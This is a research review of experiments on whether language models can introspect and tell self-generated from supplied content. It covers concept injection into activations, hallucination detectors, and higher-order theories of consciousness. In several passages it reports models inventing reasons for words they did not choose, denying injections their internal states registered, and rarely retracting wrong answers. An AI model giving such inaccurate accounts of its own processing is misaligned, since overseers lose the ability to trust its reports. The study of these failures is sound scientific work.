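In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard gave six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families a version of the task that Garrison and colleagues gave to people. On some trials, the model received both words of a pair and had to copy the second. On others, it received the first word and a blank to fill with a word of its own. It then labelled the second word "external" or "internal" and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

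In the first experiment, each model judged each word immediately after writing it. All six models identified their own words perfectly. They were less consistent with supplied words, and Gemma 3 12B labelled only 48% of these correctly in one version. In many of the errors, the model had replaced the supplied word with one of its own when copying it, so the label it gave, "internal", was arguably right.

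The perfect scores show little about the models' access to their own states. The user's message, which contained either a word or a blank, was still in the context when the model made its judgement, so anyone with a transcript could have scored just as well.

Chat programs make the source of most text even more obvious. They start each message with a marker that identifies it as the user's or the model's, and the model receives these markers along with the text. It can therefore work out who wrote a sentence from the marker before it. Human memories have no such labels, according to Johnson and her colleagues. In the word-pair task the markers aren't quite enough, because the model writes the second word in its own message whether or not the user supplied it, but the user's message shows which was the case.

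In the second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 word pairs, then saw only the first word of each pair and had to say whether the second had been supplied or was their own. Average accuracy was 66% for supplied words and 48% for the models' own. Much of this difference came from a bias toward answering "external", meaning supplied. Without feedback, the models gave that answer for 76% of the supplied words and 62% of their own. People show a similar bias when they remember imagined words as perceived ones. Most models had near-zero sensitivity to the source, though Llama 3.3 70B reached about 2.0 with 10 pairs and 1.6 with 20.

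Telling the models after each answer whether they had been right brought both averages to about 57%, but the effect varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 became slightly better at 10 pairs, while Gemma 3 12B began to answer wrongly more than half the time. The models' confidence barely indicated whether an answer was right, averaging only 0.001 points higher on the six-point scale for right answers than for wrong ones.

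Unlike participants in Garrison's human memory tests, who had only their memories, the models could normally still read the word or the blank after the delay, because the earlier messages were part of the same conversation. Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at their software's default, so some early pairs may have dropped out of the longer conversations. Where the pairs remained, the errors may reflect a poor search of the text, and they provide as little evidence about internal access as the perfect scores do.

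### Planting a concept in the activations

To test internal access, researchers use concept injection to give a model content that isn't in the text. They record the model's activations just before it answers a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtract the average activations for other words. The difference is a direction that roughly represents bread. While the model processes an unrelated prompt, they add a multiple of this direction to its activations, as Ferrando and colleagues did with the unknown-name pattern.

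In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released by Anthropic in 2025, Lindsey (2026) used concept injection to ask Claude models about their own states. Lindsey told the models that a researcher can inject "thoughts", then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. In the version of the prompt reproduced in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the models are also told that a thought will be injected on half of the trials.

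Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, because a model that had already written "bread" for no reason could have inferred the injection from its own text. With the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen words, and Opus 4 did about as well. Opus 4.1 never reported an injection when there was none.

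The failures varied with the strength of the injection. The model usually missed weak ones. Sometimes it denied detecting anything but was clearly affected. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." With strong injections it could lose track of the question, and an injection of "dust" led it to claim there was a faint speck of dust.

In a second experiment, Lindsey injected a word such as "bread" while the model was reading an unrelated sentence. When asked what word it was thinking about, the model often answered "bread" or something related. It could also still repeat the sentence exactly when asked. All the Claude models did both well above chance, so they were not misreading the injected word as part of the text. But each question specified which of the two to report, so the model never had to decide whether "bread" was a thought or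 a word on the page. Lindsey suggests that different attention heads retrieve the two kinds of information and doesn't find the result particularly surprising.

A third experiment used words that the model appeared to have written. Some systems let users write the beginning of the model's reply, and those words then appear under the model's speaker marker. Lindsey made the model's reply a random word, such as "bread", and asked in the next message whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically said it was an accident. But when Lindsey had injected "bread" into the activations at an earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant to say the word and made up a reason. Injecting an unrelated word didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the reply.

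The conversation was the same with and without the injection, and the model was marked as the speaker in both, so the change in its answer must have come from the earlier activations. The question is also about origin: whether the model's own processing led to the word. To answer, the model may only need to compare the word with what it had been about to say. Michel's cue of voluntary control also relies on a match with what the person intended.

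### A bias towards "yes" and other explanations

An injection might just make a model more inclined to say "yes". Lindsey tested this by asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with control questions closer to the original. For example, they injected a concept and asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought. At many layers, the models said "yes" about as often as when asked about themselves.

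Even in a setting where that bias was low, Qwen claimed on 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and it agreed on 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias explains only part of the result.

Qwen also detected injections more often than it correctly named the injected concept. It reported 54% of injections at its best layer, but named no more than 14% correctly at any layer. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd without detecting what, and that when they name the right concept, it is because the injection pushes them to talk about it. Detecting only that something is odd could meet the internal access requirement but not the reference requirement, because it doesn't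 identify the odd content.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether models are detecting injections at all. In Lindsey's main experiment, the model's state is unusual exactly when someone has injected a concept, so a detector of unusual states would give the same answers as a detector of injections. They therefore added trials that used the prompt's wording to push the model towards a concept, without directly altering its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even when the instructions explained the difference.

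This result is evidence that the models can't tell where content came from. A monitor may use unusualness as a cue, but if it responds the same way to a strange prompt and to interference inside the network, it isn't sorting content by source. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, and those may do better.

Researchers have also asked models to predict labels calculated from the models' own activations. In an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and others, the labels recorded how strongly a model favored a fact from training, such as Paris being the capital of France, or a contradictory claim in its context, such as Rome being the capital. After seeing some examples, Llama 3 70B chose the right one of three labels 46% of the time in one version of the task and 54% in another. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that received only the initial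 representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it was right 50% and 55% of the time, respectively. The model could therefore have predicted the labels from the names in the prompt, without access to the conflict between its sources.

Training models to report their states can make the reports more accurate but harder to interpret. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tang and others suggesting that trained reports may rely on signals that merely accompany the state. For example, if every injection also made the activations larger, a model could learn to report their size.

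*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the results mixed on whether models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. It describes an experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would respond to a given input. But a model could know how it would respond to a question about bread without knowing why the word "bread" is now in its reply.

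### Seen or thought

Lindsey's models received only text. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues applied concept injection to six vision-language models, which could confuse an injected concept with something in a picture. On each trial, the model received either a plain gray image or a picture of an object. The researchers injected a concept such as "airplane" while the model wrote its answer, and the model had to fill in three fields: the main object in the image, whether a thought had been injected, and what the thought was. They scaled the injection to the existing activations, so a strength of 0.2 added a vector one fifth as long as the activation vector.

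The model succeeded if it reported an injection, named the right concept and did not also list that concept as seen. With the gray image, Gemma-3-27B succeeded for 35% of 150 concepts, and for 33% of the 100 concepts not used to choose the injection layer and strength. In 972 trials without an injection, it reported one three times (0.3%).

An injection of "airplane" might make a model write "airplane" whatever the question was. As a steering control, the researchers made the same injection but asked only for the main object and the first word that came to mind. Gemma named the concept 3% of the time. The next table compares the six models on gray images. It counts a concept as named only if the model wrote the exact word, which lowers Gemma's success rate from 35% to 31%.

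| Model | Reports an injection | Names the concept as a thought | Names it in the steering control | Lists it as seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 45% | 31% | 3% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28% | 6% | 11% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3% | 1% | 21% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 9% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 5% | Did not follow the format | 49% |

Only Gemma named concepts more often when asked about injected thoughts than in the steering control. Qwen3-VL-8B reported more injections than Gemma but seldom identified them correctly. InternVL reported an injection for 150 of 151 images when there had been none, and the thought it named was often something associated with the image, such as "ripe" for an apple.

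Gemma's reports of the source were much less stable than its ability to name the concept. As injection strength rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the share of concepts it listed as seen in the gray image rose from 0% to 51%. Replacing the gray image with a picture of an unrelated object cut Gemma's success rate from 35% to 3%, mainly because it stopped reporting injections. It usually still named the visible object correctly. Real photographs had much the same effect. LLaVA's success rate instead rose from 7% to 16% when the image showed an object.

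The researchers also injected concepts at the image tokens, using directions they had calculated from pictures. With a gray image, Gemma listed up to 62% of these concepts as seen and almost never reported an injection. When the researchers injected random directions at the same positions, Gemma reported an injection in up to 46% of trials. It could apparently detect meaningless interference with the image tokens, but it treated meaningful concepts as part of the picture.

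A reality monitor could understandably make that mistake. In a model of this design, content at the image tokens normally comes from the image, so position is a good cue to origin. The injection makes that cue misleading, much as the expert's intervention does in Grice's clock example. But the result doesn't show that Gemma has a monitor, because a model without one would also describe whatever was at the image tokens.

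### Comparison with the human reality threshold

In Dijkstra and Fleming's account, people mistake imagery for reality when the total signal is strong enough. Gemma's responses to stronger injections look similar. At a strength of 0.1, it usually missed the injection. At 0.2, when it reported the injection, it most often described it as a thought. At 0.4, it listed it as seen about half the time. These ranges resemble the three outcomes the theory seems to need: not worth passing on, imagined, and present to the senses.

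The likeness may be superficial, though. A person who imagines a grating produces the image in the usual way, whereas an injection is a change that no ordinary input would make. Strengths of 0.4 or more could also prevent Gemma from answering in the required format. A strong push towards "airplane" may put the word into any field that accepts a noun, including the one for the main object. The steering control used a strength of 0.2, so it doesn't rule out this effect at 0.4.

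A more natural test would have the model produce the imagery itself. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues took a step toward this by telling Gemma to imagine one object while it wrote a fixed sentence about a picture of another. For 95% to 99% of concepts, the imagined object's direction was more active in the later layers when they told Gemma to imagine the object than when they told it not to think about the object. They measured only activations and did not test whether Gemma would report the object as imagined or seen.

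The wording of the prompt also changed the reported source. The standard prompt included a sentence describing an injected thought as separate from the image. Removing that sentence, with the same injection, lowered Gemma's success rate from 35% to 10% and raised the share of concepts it listed as seen from 23% to 65%. This result is not decisive, because context may also move the human threshold.

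The effect of question order is harder to explain by a threshold. When the question about the injection came before the one about what was in the image, Gemma reported no injections. If the threshold for reality had fallen, Gemma should have reported more of the concepts as seen, but the share fell slightly, to 17%.

Strength doesn't seem to decide the source by itself either. At a strength of 0.2, Gemma was more likely to report a concept as a thought than as seen when the injection was in its answer, but more likely to report it as seen when the injection was at the image tokens. The two injections also differed in layer and in how the researchers calculated the direction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position. But it shows that equally strong injections can lead to different reports, which a single threshold on strength would not predict.

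### A report on request and an automatic monitor

The evidence that models can access their internal states is stronger than the evidence that they can tell where content came from. When Opus 4.1 or Gemma named an injected concept, neither the text nor the image had supplied it, so the report must have depended on the activations. Both models failed on most trials, but their false alarms were so rare that even occasional success requires some access.

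The strongest evidence that models can tell where content came from is Lindsey's experiment, which inserted words into a model's response. The model's answer about whether the words were its own changed with what it had been about to say. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried a visual version with Gemma and did not find the effect. Gemma rejected 99% of the wrong answers they had written for it, and it accepted at most 1.3% when they injected the matching concept beforehand. It may have judged the answers only by whether they agreed with the picture. The ability to use earlier activations to recognize one's own content may therefore be limited to certain models or tasks.

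All of these experiments ask the model a question, whereas the brain's reality monitor is supposed to work automatically, so that a tomato seems real to the person looking at it without anyone asking. A question might trigger a check of the model's activations that wouldn't otherwise happen. Lindsey found some evidence of this by replacing the explanation of injected thoughts with the question "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had detected the injected concept.

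A model can also fail to report information that it has. On trials where Lederman and Mahowald's models denied an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection, but later layers suppressed the difference. When Gemma had to answer the injection question first, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues raised its success rate from 0% to 39% by adding a direction associated with "yes" at a later layer, with one false alarm on 12 images. Saying "yes" more often would not by itself have produced the right concepts, so Gemma must still have had the information. In these cases, as in blindsight, it is unclear whether the monitor is strict or the report is cautious.

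Asking for a caption comes closer to testing an automatic monitor, because the request doesn't mention injected thoughts. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma to describe 108 photographs while they injected an object that wasn't in the picture. Injections at the image tokens put the object into 87% of captions. For example, Gemma described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. Yet when asked directly whether the object was in the photograph, Gemma said "yes" at most 19% of the time, compared with 7% without an injection. Unrelated or random injections had a similar effect on its answers. A model's answer to a direct question can therefore be a poor predictor of what it will describe.

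Injections during the answer, the kind that Gemma could sometimes identify as thoughts, put the object into only 5% of captions at strength 0.2 and 42% at 0.4. The low figure might mean that something kept the weaker injections out of the description, or that they were too weak to displace what was in the photograph. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to find a signal in the activations that separates injected from visible content when the model isn't asked about it, then change that signal and see whether the captions change. Singh and colleagues also call for evidence from inside the network and cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* as a first step, but that work concerns models that receive only text.

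## What a detector's verdict changes in the system, and whether that satisfies the theory

A signal in Gemma's activations that separated injected objects from visible ones would matter to the theory only if it changed what Gemma went on to write. The same is true of a detector's verdict, which has no effect until a developer builds something that uses it.

Psychologists distinguish monitoring, which is judging how one's own thinking is going, from control, which is changing it in response. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for language models, takes this distinction from Nelson and Narens (1990). It argues that a model with fewer right answers is often the more useful one if it flags its errors accurately. Such flags help a user even if they affect only what the model says. But the theory requires an effect on belief, meaning a change in what the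 system goes on to treat as true.

### Three uses for a verdict

Suppose a model drafting a brief writes that a ruling begins on page 412, when it begins on page 348, and a detector flags the sentence.

In the simplest design, a filter deletes the sentence before the lawyer sees it. If the filter deletes only the displayed copy, the sentence stays in the model's context, and the model can build on it, for example by later citing the fifth page of the opinion as page 416. A more thorough filter also deletes the sentence from the context, along with the activations stored for it and for everything after it. The model then continues as if it had never written 412. But the weights that produced the number have not changed, so the model may well produce it again, and the context contains no warning against it.

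A high score can instead make the program abstain or search. Obeso and colleagues' program, for example, replaced the rest of the answer with "I don't know". If the conversation continues, those words are part of the context and later text will tend to agree with them, though the model might still use 412 when a question depends indirectly on the page number. If a search adds a passage that gives the page as 348, the model will probably switch to that number because of the passage. The score only started the search, and if the search finds nothing, the model has no new evidence against 412.

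In the third design, the model itself uses the signal while generating. The familiarity circuit does this when it makes a model decline a question about an unknown name, although it usually acts before there is an answer to judge. A model can also take back what it has just written. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), a "backtracker" either corrects or retracts a flagged passage in a model's text, and a judge model checks that each retraction states exactly what it withdraws. "Let me retract the above claim" fails because it doesn't identify which part of the claim is in doubt. This standard resembles the reference requirement. But a retraction can pass even if the original claim was true, and the model may keep relying on a claim after retracting it.

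### A test of reliance

Researchers could test this by letting the model write 412, delivering the verdict, and then asking a question that depends on the page number without mentioning it, such as where in the volume the opinion's fifth page falls. A model that still relies on 412 would answer 416.

| Still gives 412 as the first page | Still gives 416 as the fifth page | What the verdict changed |
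|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Only what the model says |
| No | No | Possibly what the model treats as true |

The test needs controls, including a run with no verdict, because the model might give 416 only some of the time without one. Flagging a neighbouring sentence would show whether any interruption makes the model more cautious, and flagging a true claim would show whether a verdict affects the model even when it is wrong, as a reality monitor's would.

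How the verdict reaches the model also matters. If the program inserts "This claim has no support" into the context and the model drops the claim, it has responded to a written warning, much as it might respond to one from a user. To distinguish this from an automatic effect, the researchers could tell the model that the detector has malfunctioned. If the model immediately returned to 416, it would have been treating the verdict as advice. Under the theory, the verdict should keep some influence even when other knowledge overrides it.

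### Retracted papers and competing answers

A verdict can't change a model that never receives it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models answered that the article had not been retracted. They made only 28 false claims of retraction in a set of 34,070 other articles. So the models mostly answered "not retracted", which is correct for almost every article. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, confidently stated a claim that the scientific record had since corrected. These results show that correcting the literature doesn't correct the model. They are weak evidence about flagged claims, because the models may have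 been trained on the articles but not on the retraction notices.

Models can also retract their own answers. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that they do so infrequently, depending on an internal state that the researchers call belief. The researchers measured this state with probes, and changing it by altering activations affected whether the model retracted. A model whose internal state represents its wrong answer as true doesn't retract it. A retraction is therefore better evidence of what the model treats as true than a filter's deletion is. However, belief determines retraction in the experiment, whereas in the theory the reality monitor's verdict is supposed to determine belief.

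Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, provide a way to measure such states during reasoning. They gave Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B prompts such as "According to the BBC, the capital of France is New York" and then asked for the capital. They treat the representations of Paris and New York that arise in the model as competing beliefs. To find out whether a particular activation state represents Paris, they insert it into a separate run that begins "Sure, I'll tell you about", and check whether the model writes about Paris. A belief's dominance is the share of states, over all layers and all tokens of the reasoning, from which they can recover it:

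belief dominance = states that yield the belief / all states examined

If a model with 80 layers reasons for 50 tokens, it produces 4,000 states. If 1,200 of them yield Paris and 600 yield New York, the dominance scores are 0.30 and 0.15, and Paris leads by 0.15.

The leading belief changed with the credibility of the quoted source and with instructions about whom to trust. It also predicted the final answer, and when the researchers amplified one belief, the model gave the answer they intended in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. With this measure, the reliance test could show whether a flag weakens 412 inside the model or only keeps it out of the text.

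"Belief" may be too strong a word for this measure, because a model that explains at length why New York is wrong also has New York in many of its states. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues average over the whole response to reduce this problem. They also conclude that models can report which belief dominates, but as Singh and colleagues found, a simple classifier given only the names did about as well. Even if the reports are real, they don't show that monitoring changes the beliefs, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues write only that it "potentially" does.

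### Michel's robot

Michel illustrates the effect on belief with an example adapted from Lau's book. A robot has colour sensors, a monitor and a general system for forming rational beliefs. Noise sometimes activates the red sensor when nothing red is present. If the monitor classifies this activity as reflecting the world, the robot becomes strongly disposed to believe that it is facing something red. If it knows from other evidence that it isn't, it could say so and add, "I still have the urge to believe that there's something red."

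Michel also supposes that the robot's red and blue signals are so similar that the monitor outputs a pointer to the same address for both. The robot could learn that people call the surfaces by different names, but the surfaces would still be the same to it. It therefore judges colours by how its own sensors respond rather than by the surfaces' physical properties. Michel thinks such a robot is as good a guess as any about what a conscious artificial system would look like.

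None of the three detector designs clearly produces the robot's urge. A filter's verdict can persist despite contrary evidence, because the filter will delete a true sentence however much evidence the model has for it. But this doesn't give the model an urge to doubt the sentence. In the search design, the new passage replaces whatever influence the score had. A signal inside the model is the best candidate, but it would have to keep its influence when the model receives contrary information.

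Steinmetz Yalon's prompts suggest that models are easily swayed, since a sentence about whom to trust can change which belief prevails. But the robot's beliefs can also change, and only its urge persists. The closest equivalent in a language model would be a representation of Paris that kept influencing reasoning after the model had accepted New York. Even that would be a persistent memory of a fact, and it would resemble the robot's urge only if a monitor's verdict sustained it.

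### Four indicators and a way to build them

Butlin and colleagues divide the demands of higher-order theories into four indicators. HOT-2 concerns monitoring, and the related HOT-3 concerns belief and action. HOT-1 requires perception that is noisy or that the system can also generate from within, because a monitor can only sort activity that has several possible sources. HOT-4 requires a "quality space" like the one that gives Michel's robot its sense of which colours are alike. Deep neural networks represent similar inputs in similar ways, so HOT-4 may be fairly easy to satisfy.

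Lau has suggested that generative adversarial networks may have HOT-1 and HOT-2. If a program that sorts real photographs from artificial ones can satisfy the monitoring indicator, some hallucination detectors probably can too. But Lau and Michel deny that any current AI system meets all of the theory's conditions, and they emphasize that the monitor's output must go to a system for general belief and rational decisions. Butlin and colleagues explain that a label means "real" only because the system tends to rely on whatever has that label. By this standard, a filter's label "unsupported" has meaning only for the developer, not the model.

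Butlin and colleagues also describe a way to build the whole arrangement. One network would turn sensory data into perceptual representations. Other networks would read its layers and estimate the probability that each representation is accurate. They could learn this by averaging noisy signals over time, comparing sounds with visual input, or testing whether an image moves as expected when the system moves.

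The reasoning network would then use these estimates as "real" tags, multiplying its usual attention score for each representation by that representation's tag. Suppose a red dot and an imagined dog are both relevant to the current task, with scores of 0.8, but their tags are 0.9 and 0.1. The products are 0.72 and 0.08, so the dog influences the reasoning less. The reasoning network can't alter the tags, so a hallucination that gets a high tag by mistake keeps influencing the reasoning even when the network has other evidence that it is false.

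This design shows what a detector would need, but it has a weakness. Butlin and colleagues write that if the system imagined an apple coherently enough, the monitor would tag it "real", as it would a seen apple. Such a monitor estimates whether content is accurate or plausible, and would often fail to identify where it came from. People with extremely vivid imagery don't mistake what they imagine for what they see.

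Having an indicator doesn't settle whether a system is conscious. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, the 2025 journal paper, uses indicators to inform credences, which are degrees of confidence. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, a commentary on this approach, writes the update as

new odds = old odds × P(indicator | conscious) / P(indicator | not conscious)

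Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a chatbot is conscious. If conscious systems are five times as likely as unconscious ones to have the indicator, finding it raises that chance to about 5%. But if any hallucination detector counted, developers could give the indicator to almost any chatbot. Unconscious systems would then often have it too, and it would be very weak evidence of consciousness. If conscious systems were only 1.2 times as likely to have it, for example, finding it would raise the chance only to about 1.2%.

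Nobody can measure the ratio for AI systems, because that would require examples already known to be conscious or not. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) predicts that this ignorance will last. It lists ten features that may be essential to consciousness, including awareness of one's own experiences and their availability for reasoning, and argues that we can't learn which of them are essential through introspection or near-term science.

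### Agents that keep a record of what they imagined

Some AI systems represent simulated and observed situations in the same format. Dreamer, a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change after each action. When the agent acts in its environment, it computes a state from the current camera image and its memory of earlier steps, but when it simulates, it predicts the state from memory alone. Training pushes the predicted states towards those computed with the image. One network, the actor, learns from simulated sequences which actions to choose, then chooses real actions from observed states.

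This satisfies the common code requirement better than any chatbot does. But Dreamer never treats a simulated step as a real one, because separate routines run the simulation and the real environment. A simulated action can't reach the motors, and Dreamer doesn't have to infer where a state came from because each routine handles only one source.

Dreamer satisfies the theory by one standard, because its program perfectly stops simulated steps from having the effects of observed ones, and Michel regards this kind of separation as the monitor's main function. It would be odd to require a system to infer which steps were simulated when it could simply record them as such. A brain can't easily use the same solution, because people imagine and see at the same time, as when someone looks at a door and imagines a couch going through it.

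However, the record does only part of a reality monitor's job. If a faulty camera adds a red patch to the image, the program still treats the resulting state as observed, so the record doesn't protect against noise. The record also labels each state as a whole. When a ball rolls behind a box, the agent's state may still contain the ball because its memory predicts that the ball is there. The program counts that state as observed, even though the current image supplied nothing about the ball. A reality monitor would have to separate the observed contents of the state from the predicted ones.

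The record also has no effect on anything like belief, because the actor receives each state without a label and responds to simulated and observed states in the same way. Keeping a record removes the need to infer whether a step was simulated, but it doesn't satisfy the theory. A version that gave the actor the label, and trained it to rely only on observed content when forming plans, would come closer to doing so. The speaker markers in a chat are a partial record of this kind, but they don't show whether the model copied or invented what it wrote.

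### Confidence judged from outside

Models are often more confident in their answers when they are right, but this doesn't by itself show that they monitor their own states. In 2024, a researcher whom Patrick Butlin mentored found that a model could produce good confidence ratings without any access to those states. It could read its answer and judge it as it would judge anyone else's. It could estimate how hard the question is, knowing that more people can name the capital of France than the king of Spain in 1800. Or it could have learned from its training text that models like it are bad at algebra.

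The researcher proposed a test that would rule out most of this. A model answers a set of questions and rates its confidence in each answer. An experimenter then alters the model's activations to make it worse at some of the questions, and asks them all again. The questions haven't changed, so a model that bases its confidence only on their difficulty should be as confident as before. A model with access to its own states might become less confident on the questions it now answers worse.

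The test scores confidence by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 on each of four questions, and the impairment makes it answer two of them wrong. If its confidence stays at 0.9 on all four, the score is 0.41. If its confidence falls to 0.4 on the two wrong answers, the score is 0.085, which would suggest that the model had detected the impairment.

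The impaired model writes different answers, so it could recognize a bad one just by reading it. Asking for its confidence before it answers would rule this out. A positive result would then be good evidence of internal access and would complement the injection experiments, but it would still concern the model's reliability rather than the source of a particular piece of content. The researcher also pointed out that many of the usual questions test memory or reasoning, and suggested reading comprehension as closer to perception.

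### How well a detector could fit the indicator

The argument that a detector can satisfy the indicator starts from Butlin and colleagues' working hypothesis about computation, under which the monitor can be a probe in a computer instead of a network of neurons. The probe reads a state, and a program could use its score as a "real" tag that reduces attention to the flagged content. The score would then automatically affect the model's later reasoning, which couldn't cancel the effect. In a vision-language model, the content would include representations of a picture, so "perceptual" would be a reasonable description. The indicator's wording mentions reliability, not origin, so a probe trained on truth labels would not obviously violate it.

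That case is strong for a system someone could build, but weaker for the detectors developers use now. A text model receives "348" as exact tokens, with no sensory noise between the page and its input, so there is no signal-to-noise ratio to measure. Vision-language models only reduce this difficulty, because in the usual design imagined content never reaches the image encoder.

Most detectors also learn to recognize whether a statement is true or supported, rather than where it came from. Developers could train them on labels of origin instead, but these are hard to obtain when a fact is in both the context and the weights. This objection doesn't apply under the looser reading of the theory, which concerns reliability.

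The clearest failure of current detectors is that their verdicts have no effect on belief. This is probably also the easiest failure to repair, at least in part, because tags could make a model attend less to flagged content. It is harder to establish whether the model would then have beliefs for the tags to affect, since HOT-3 requires a general system in which any belief can influence any other belief and what the system does. Steering a choice between Paris and New York is only modest evidence of such a system.

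The table compares the five detector families and two of the models' own abilities with the five requirements. Common code is a property of the model being inspected, so the entries in that column describe the kind of model people use the detector on.

| | Common code | Origin | Internal access | Reference | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Unknown: they work on any text, including a person's | Unmet: they test support, not cause | Unmet: they read only finished text | Unmet: they point to a sentence, not a state | Unmet: a developer decides what to do with the verdict |
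| Measures of context use | Partly met: supplied and stored facts share activations | Partly met: some estimate cause, but fail when both sources hold the fact | Partly met: some read activations, others only answer probabilities | Partly met: scores belong to one answer, but an outside program keeps the link | Unmet: the model doesn't receive the score |
| Repeated sampling | Partly met: as above | Unmet: steady copying and steady recall score the same | Unmet: it reads finished answers, though entropy probes read activations | Unmet: entropy belongs to the question | Unmet: the score stays outside the model |
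| Activation classifiers | Partly met: as above | Unmet: they mix truth, familiarity and recall | Partly met: they read activations, but work almost as well on other models' text | Partly met: a score belongs to a token, but an outside program keeps the link | Unmet: the score has no role until a developer gives it one |
| Image-grounding checks | Partly met: image and expectation share a code only after the encoder | Partly met: comparing runs shows what the image added, but misses expected details | Partly met: some probes read activations, other checks read only the answer | Partly met: some scores apply to single words | Unmet: contrastive decoding changes words without issuing a verdict |
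| Familiarity circuit | Partly met: as for other text models | Unmet: it classifies a name, not the source of an answer | Met: it is part of the model and works on its activations | Partly met: it is tied to the name, not to the answer | Partly met: it affects whether the model answers, but its effect on later reasoning is unknown |
| Reports of injected concepts | Partly met: injected and supplied content can share activations | Partly met: some answers follow earlier activations, but others confuse the source | Partly met: models succeed on a minority of trials | Partly met: models sometimes name the concept and sometimes notice only that something is odd | Unknown: the reports come only when someone asks |
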